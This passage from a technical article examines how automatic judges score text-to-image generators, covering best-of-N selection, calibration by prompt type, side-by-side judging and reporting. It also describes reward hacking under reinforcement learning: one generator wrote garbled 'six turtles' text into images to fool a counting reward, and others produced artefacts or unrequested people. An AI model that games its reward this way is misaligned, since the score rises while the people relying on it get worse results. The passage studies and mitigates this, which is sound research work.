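| 16 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.94 | 19% | 0.92 | 59% |

The image selected for a counting prompt is faithful only if the *N* images include at least one faithful image and no near miss. The probability of this is 0.9^*N* − 0.4^*N*. As *N* grows, the average score keeps rising, while faithfulness on counts first improves and then collapses. With 16 images, even human labels would show overall faithfulness improving from 50% to 59%, and the collapse on counts would be visible only if someone separated the prompt types.

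The outcome depends on how the judge scores near misses relative to faithful images. If both scored 0.90 and the system broke ties at random, 83% of the selected counting images would be faithful with *N* = 16. Selection helps less if the judge ignores the extra object, and it lowers the share of faithful images if the judge prefers images with the extra object.

Rare errors matter too. If near misses made up 1% of counting images, a labelled sample of 300 would contain only about three, but best-of-16 selection would still choose a near miss for 15% of prompts, and best-of-128 for 72%.

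*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* measured the gain from using real judges to select among images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated from 398 prompts. It counted an image as correct if two other automatic judges both passed it.

| How the image was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One image, no selection | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16 by CLIPScore | 47.2% |
| Best of 16 by VQAScore's method with InternVL3.5-8B | 58.8% |
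| Any correct image among the 16 | 75.6% |

Doubling the number of images to 32 raised the InternVL result to only 60.3%. The generator often drew a correct image that the selecting judge did not choose.

### What training adds

Training a generator changes what it draws, so it can produce images unlike any used in the original check of the judge, whereas selection can only choose among images that the generator already draws.

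Because Flow-GRPO standardises rewards within each prompt, a small preference can have more influence as training succeeds. A group of 24 images, scored as in the counting example above, might have 12 faithful images, 10 clear failures and 2 near misses early in training. Later it might have 20 faithful images and 4 near misses.

| Image | Score | Adjusted reward, early | Adjusted reward, later |
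|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 | +0.83 | −0.45 |
| Near miss | 0.95 | +0.95 | +2.24 |
| Clear failure | 0.10 | −1.18 | none left |

At first, training makes faithful images more likely, almost as much as it does near misses. Once the clear failures are gone, faithful images score below average, so training makes them less likely. The judge's score and faithfulness can therefore rise together for a while, until faithfulness starts to fall as the score keeps rising.

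*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The reward and PickScore, which was not used in training, both rose at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. This evidence is indirect because PickScore is itself a judge. The generator also began adding people that no prompt had requested and drifted towards an anime style.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator adding another unrequested person, to a picture of a chef's hat behind a snowball. The generator had been trained on HPSv3, a later version of the Human Preference Score, which still gave the image a high score. The extra person might not violate that prompt, but adding one would violate "a kitchen with no people".

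The average reward can also rise while the reward for some prompts falls. Flow-GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving far from its original behaviour. Zhang and Liu compared public versions trained with and without the penalty, using GenEval's detector and requiring exact counts. Without it, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.92, compared with 0.91 with it. But scores for ten of the 553 prompts fell by more than 0.10, compared with one prompt when the penalty was used. Training without the penalty lowered the success rate for "a white sandwich" from 28% to 3%, while training with it raised the rate to 84%.

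The version without the penalty also changed its images to fit the detector's categories. It drew "a purple bear" as an animal instead of a toy, so the detector now passed it. Its images shared a pale background, and different random seeds gave nearly identical compositions. When all the images for a prompt look alike, the judge can make the same mistake on every one.

The best-known early case involves counting. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a reward that measured how well LLaVA's description of each image matched the prompt. For prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, the images became much more faithful but also more cartoon-like.

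Black and colleagues optimised an image generator for a reward from LLaVA. For prompts that asked for a number of animals, the generator started to write text resembling the requested number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles below garbled lettering close to "six turtles". The text raised the reward even though the count was wrong. The researchers knew of no general-purpose way to prevent this kind of over-optimisation. Their models are long outdated, but the case is still a clear example of a reward that worked for one kind of prompt and failed for another.

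### Four rewards and the artefacts they allowed

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but makes the intended result worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards by training the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each.

| Reward | What it scores | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | Higher preference and aesthetic scores, lower compositional scores, over-saturated colours |
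| Grounding DINO | Whether a detector finds the requested objects | Higher detector scores, lower preference and aesthetic scores, simpler scenes |
| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned multimodal model thinks the image matches the prompt | Higher ORM scores, lower preference and aesthetic scores, simpler scenes |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Steadier, moderate gains, but still over-saturated colours |

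VQAScore did not rise consistently under any of them. With HPS alone, the metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

Optimising for each of the four rewards produced images with structural artefacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A distorted racket may still count as a racket, but a duplicated object makes the image unfaithful when the prompt specifies a number, and a fused object can fail a prompt that asks for two separate things.

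Hong and colleagues then tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with artefacts. Counting ties as half, HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs and ImageReward, the best existing reward, in 68%. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. A tie is often correct for a judge that is supposed to ignore image quality, but training on tied scores does not discourage artefacts.

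Their remedy is an additional reward called ArtifactReward, which is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward was higher for the clean image in 80% of the pairs. The next table shows its effect on the smaller version of Janus-Pro, graded from 0 to 1 on the WISE benchmark. Consistency is the grade for matching the prompt.

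| Training reward | Realism alone | Realism with ArtifactReward | Consistency alone | Consistency with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.296 | 0.300 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.291 | 0.315 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.321 | 0.334 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.319 | 0.334 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism far more than faithfulness. On the larger Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered consistency from 0.434 to 0.416, and adding ArtifactReward raised it only to 0.426. GPT-4o gave all these grades, so the study does not establish that people would see the same improvements.

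### Gains by prompt type according to people

Training a generator on a judge's score does not always lead to reward hacking. *Z-Reward* (2026) found that people preferred the trained generator's images overall in blind comparisons on 400 prompts, including prompts that tested attribute binding and spatial relations. This overall preference could still hide a decline on one prompt type, or reflect better-looking images rather than more faithful ones.

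*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* provides human labels that can be compared by prompt type. For each of its 398 prompts, people judged one image from the Flow-GRPO generator and one that InternVL3.5-8B selected from 16 made by the untrained generator. Two automatic judges, one based on an object detector and the other on Qwen3-VL-8B, scored the same 796 images.

| Judged by | Best of 16 correct | Trained generator correct | Training's lead |
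|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 points |
| Detector-based judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 points |

The overall human result combines two very different results. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, people rated the trained generator ahead by 37 points. On the other 319, best-of-16 was ahead by 2 points, within the margin of error. A second round of labels on newly drawn images gave leads of 39 and 2 points.

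The improvement on positions is real, even though training used an automatic reward. People judged 92% of the trained generator's position images correct. When a person looked through eight images from the untrained generator for each position prompt, they found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts.

The automatic judges' errors explain why they misjudged the overall lead. The detector-based judge passed 90% of the correct trained images but 79% of the correct selected ones. The gap was about 21 points on prompts with colours and 5 points on the rest. The judge used the same colour classifier as the training reward, but switching to another classifier did not remove the gap.

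Qwen3-VL-8B passed 95% of the correct images from both the trained generator and the set selected by InternVL. But it passed 35% of the wrong selected images, compared with 19% of the wrong images from the trained generator. InternVL had chosen each selected image over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have errors that vision-language models miss. After correction for multiple tests, only Qwen3-VL-8B's result differed significantly from people's. The paper recommends using a different kind of judge from both the training reward and the model that selects images, or checking the selected images by hand.

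## What to do when a judge fails on some prompt types

The right fix depends on the kind of fault. The three main faults affect different terms in the straight-line approximation, expected score = *a*ₜ + *b*ₜ · *f*.

| Fault on one prompt type | Sign in the human-labelled data | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | *a*ₜ differs, *b*ₜ is the same | A separate cut-off or calibration curve |
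| Weaker slope | *b*ₜ is smaller | A different judge, a stronger backbone or side-by-side comparison |
| Inverted relation | *b*ₜ is below zero | A different scoring rule |

A constant shift needs no repair if the scores only serve to choose among images for the same prompt.

### Correcting a constant shift

Suppose people label images until they have 50 faithful and 50 unfaithful ones for each prompt type, and the judge's average scores are as follows.

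| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Counting | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Counting images score 0.15 lower at both levels, so the evaluator can add 0.15 to every counting score or lower the cut-off for counting from 0.60 to 0.45. If scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, a common cut-off of 0.60 passes 95% of faithful colour images but only 75% of faithful counting images. Lowering the counting cut-off to 0.45 raises the second figure to 95%. With this few labels, the estimated difference of 0.15 has a margin of error of about 0.04.

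A calibration curve corrects score shifts that differ in size across the scale. The evaluator groups the labelled images for one prompt type by score and replaces each score with the share of faithful images in its group. The curve depends on how many of the labelled images are faithful, so a curve fitted to a weak generator's images will give probabilities that are too low for a strong generator.

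To correct a pass rate, the evaluator needs the share *s* of faithful images that the judge passes and the share *q* of unfaithful ones. The true share of faithful images is then

*h* = (judge's pass rate − *q*) / (*s* − *q*)

If the judge passes 60% of counting images overall, 75% of the faithful ones (*s*) and 15% of the unfaithful ones (*q*), the estimated share of faithful images is *h* = (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15) = 75%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The estimate becomes unstable when *s* and *q* are close. If they differ by only 0.10, an error of one percentage point in the overall pass rate shifts *h* by ten points.

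The two rates can also differ between the models being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions. The first was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

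The same danger exists for images. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, the detector-based judge passed a larger share of the trained generator's correct images than of the correct images selected from the untrained generator. Correcting both generators' scores with the trained generator's pass rates would widen the trained generator's lead from 10.8 points to almost 14, but people found a lead of 5.5. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the rates for each generator as well as each prompt type.

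### Repairing a weaker slope

A judge can have a weaker slope on one prompt type and still separate faithful images from unfaithful ones equally well. The judge from Case B gives faithful counting images 0.60 and unfaithful ones 0.10, so stretching the scale is enough to fix it. If the AUROC is also lower on counting, stretching the scale magnifies the judge's mistakes along with the differences it gets right, and the evaluator needs better scores.

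One option is to route each prompt type to the judge that agrees best with people on it. The specialised GenSpace pipeline, for example, did much better than general models on directions from an object's own viewpoint. Routing is less useful when one judge is best on every type, as DEPICT was on every skill in GenAI-Bench. A judge may also come out best on a small sample by luck, so the evaluator should choose on half the labelled prompts and confirm the choice on the rest. Each judge then needs its own calibration before anyone compares scores across types.

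A stronger backbone is the simplest change to try. When Ramos and colleagues moved DEPICT from Qwen3-VL-4B to Qwen3.5-27B, its correlation with human ratings rose by 0.06 to 0.09 on three benchmarks. In the second human check of *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a 38-billion-parameter model picked a correct image for 75.4% of prompts, compared with 71.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, though part of this gain may be chance. But a better judge cannot pick a correct image if the generator hasn't drawn one, and on position prompts the larger model's picks were still 34 points behind the trained generator.

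The third option is to show the judge two images and ask which is better. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the models and human preferences the same and changing only how the judge was asked. The table gives the share of human choices that each model matched.

| Model | Generated images, single scores | Generated images, side by side | Edited images, single scores | Edited images, side by side |
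|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 48.2% | 54.7% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.7% | 61.9% | 53.4% | 75.0% |

Part of the gain comes from ties. With single scores, Qwen3-VL-8B gave both edited images the same score in 23.5% of pairs, and each tie counted as a failure. Counting each tie as half a success would raise its result from 58.3% to about 70%, which still leaves a gain of about 14 points.

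GenArena shows its judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and makes it choose each time. If the two choices conflict, the pair counts as a tie. When GenArena let the judge declare ties itself, it did so in almost 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner. Forced choices also have a drawback, since in FOCUS even harmless edits usually affected the verdict in side-by-side comparisons.

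Li, Qu and colleagues also ranked seven image-editing models. The ranking from side-by-side comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the public leaderboard LMArena, compared with 0.36 for the ranking from single scores. This is weak evidence, because seven models are too few to rule out chance and the two rankings used different judge models. The benchmark also focuses on editing, its criteria go beyond faithfulness to the text, and it has no separate results for counts, relations, binding or negation. An evaluator would have to test whether side-by-side comparison improves judging on the prompt type where the judge fails.

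Side-by-side comparison also can't make scores comparable across prompt types, and it requires many more judge calls during training. Comparing every pair of the 24 images in a Flow-GRPO group, in both orders, takes 552 calls, instead of 24 to score each image separately.

### Inverted scores and combined judges

A new cut-off or a rising calibration curve cannot fix an inverted relation, because the unfaithful image still scores at least as high as the faithful one. Reversing the scale can also fail. In the earlier example of "a kitchen with no people", subtracting each fixed-YES score from 1 would rank the empty garden first. The scoring rule has to change, either to one that records "no" as the expected answer where needed or to DEPICT's agreement rule.

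A bigger backbone is not a substitute. Ramos and colleagues ran both rules on three sizes of Qwen3.5. The Winoground figures are group scores, and random guessing scores 25% on NegBench.

| Backbone size | Soft-TIFA, Winoground | Soft-TIFA, NegBench | DEPICT, NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 52.0% | 17.6% | 85.9% |
| 9 billion | 57.5% | 15.6% | 84.7% |
| 27 billion | 64.8% | 19.1% | 86.9% |

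Soft-TIFA improved steadily on Winoground but stayed below guessing on NegBench at every size.

Combining judges can help if they make different mistakes. The next table compares two combinations. DEPICT averages VQAScore and the agreement score, while the other averages VQAScore and Soft-TIFA. All scores use Qwen3.5-27B. The first three rows are rank correlations with human ratings, and RichHF-18K is another collection of rated images.

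| Benchmark | VQAScore | Agreement score | VQAScore + agreement (DEPICT) | VQAScore + Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 0.698 | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.696 |
| TIFA's benchmark | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| RichHF-18K | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Winoground | 75.5% | 65.8% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| NegBench | 84.7% | 88.3% | 86.9% | 62.2% |

DEPICT's two components, VQAScore and the agreement score, ranked 19% of GenAI-Bench image pairs differently. On those pairs, DEPICT was right 60% of the time, VQAScore 53% and the agreement score 47%. Averaging with Soft-TIFA did about as well on three benchmarks but lowered accuracy on NegBench from 84.7% to 62.2%. Even DEPICT was slightly less accurate on NegBench than the agreement score alone, so the best combination may differ by prompt type.

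Another way to combine judges is to pass an image only if both judges pass it. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, this rule cut the share of wrong selected images that passed from 34.7% with Qwen3-VL-8B alone to 11.0%. But it also rejected 22% of the correct ones and overstated the trained generator's lead, because it still had the detector's uneven errors.

### Estimating averages from a few human labels

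If the goal is a trustworthy average for each prompt type, the judge doesn't have to be repaired at all. Prediction-powered estimation uses the judge to score many images and human labels to measure its average error. For each type,

estimate = average judge score on the unlabelled images − average of (judge score − human label) on the labelled images

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the correction separately within groups, which here would be prompt types. With *N* unlabelled and *n* labelled images, the approximate 95% interval is

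estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of scores / *N* + variance of errors / *n*)

Suppose the judge from Case B scores 2,200 images of each type, and people label a random 200 of them. In the labelled samples, 79% of the colour images and 82% of the counting images are faithful.

| | Colour | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge score, 2,000 unlabelled images | 0.740 | 0.500 |
| Average judge error, 200 labelled images | −0.058 | −0.310 |
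| Corrected estimate | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.03 |
| Human labels alone | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |

The correction reduces the judge's 24-point gap to about one point, which is within the margin of error of about three. The intervals are narrow because this invented judge never confuses faithful and unfaithful images. A pass/fail judge that was always wrong would make the interval about twice as wide as the one from human labels alone. Fisch and colleagues therefore multiply the judge's scores by a weight, chosen separately for each group, that approaches zero when the scores carry no information. On one set of text summaries, their method with 300 human ratings was about as precise as 600 human ratings alone.

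A simpler design may do almost as well. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted text outputs into ten bins by judge score, had people label the same proportion of each bin, and averaged the human labels with weights for bin size. Adding the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0 to 5.3%. They recommend this design as a starting point. For images, the evaluator would create the bins separately within each prompt type.

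The bins should not be too narrow. In one dataset with four task groups and only 100 labels, ten bins per group left most bins with two labels, and five per group worked better. Collecting more labels where the judge's confidence seemed low sometimes halved the error, but once raised it by 72% because the judge had high confidence in many cases it got wrong.

These methods require randomly chosen images and accurate labels. They also correct only averages, so they can't be used to decide which individual images to reject when filtering or reward during training.

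### When to report types separately or ask people

A combined score is misleading if the conclusion drawn from it depends on an arbitrary mix of prompts. In the first human check in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, the trained generator was 36.7 points ahead on position prompts but 2.2 behind on the others, so it wins overall only if more than about 6% of the prompts ask for a position. A user who never asks for positions would have no reason to prefer it. Reporting a separate score for each type gives both kinds of user the result that applies to them. The evaluator should also withhold a combined score if the judge fails the ordering condition on any type and no correction is available. Otherwise, the evaluator should state the weight of each type alongside any combined score.

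Human checks are most useful where the judge is least reliable, so people should check prompt types on which it ranks images wrongly, images with scores near a cut-off, cases where two different kinds of judge disagree, and images that another model selected.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) gives a more formal rule for text. A judge decides a case only when it is confident enough to meet a chosen level of agreement with people, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model. On part of a chatbot benchmark, this rule guaranteed over 80% agreement while the judges decided almost 80% of cases. A person could decide the rest. For images, the evaluator would need a separate confidence threshold for each prompt type, because 80% agreement overall could mean 90% on three types and 50% on the fourth.

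### What to publish with a judge

Fiedler proposes a checklist for reports that rely on model judges. Reports should state whether and how the figures were corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether the compared models shared it, and what the confidence intervals cover. They should also give the judge's pass rates on correct and incorrect cases, and the difference in *s* − *q* between the models. A small difference is reassuring but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the interval for this difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

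For an image judge, the report should also include:

- for each prompt type, the number of labelled images, the agreement between annotators, the judge's agreement with them, and the DIF result with its interval
- the exact backbone version, the wording of the questions, the scoring rule and any cut-offs
- the generators the check covered, and whether the images were random, selected by a model or produced after training on a judge's score
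- the date of the check.

A reader can then see, for instance, that a judge passed its check for counts up to five on images from 2025 generators, but that no evidence supports using it for larger counts or newer images.

### Prompts of mixed type

Correction by type depends on reliable type labels. Suppose the judge's scores shift by 0.15 on counting prompts and not at all on colour prompts. If a fifth of the prompts labelled "counting" are colour prompts, the measured shift will be 0.12, which is too small for the counting prompts and too large for the colour prompts. Mixed prompts are harder to handle because the method of Fisch and colleagues requires groups that don't overlap. For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" involves counts, attributes and a relation.

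For prompts that mix types, a regression with one term per type needs less data than treating each combination as its own group. Four types form 15 combinations, so 600 labels would leave only 40 for each. If counting lowers scores by 0.15 and relations lower them by 0.05, the regression predicts a drop of 0.20 for prompts with both. The evaluator can test that prediction on a labelled sample of mixed prompts.

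Each question in a decomposed judge usually concerns one demand, so the evaluator can correct each answer before combining them. Templates such as those in GenEval 2 supply the type of each question automatically. Correcting answers separately works less well when the demands interact, for example when overlapping cows make both the count and the relation harder to judge.

Errors in the type labels matter least for prediction-powered estimates of an overall average. If people rate a random sample of images from every group and the evaluator weights the groups by size, these errors do not bias the estimate, though they can widen its confidence interval. They do affect the estimates for individual types and any correction to a single image's score.
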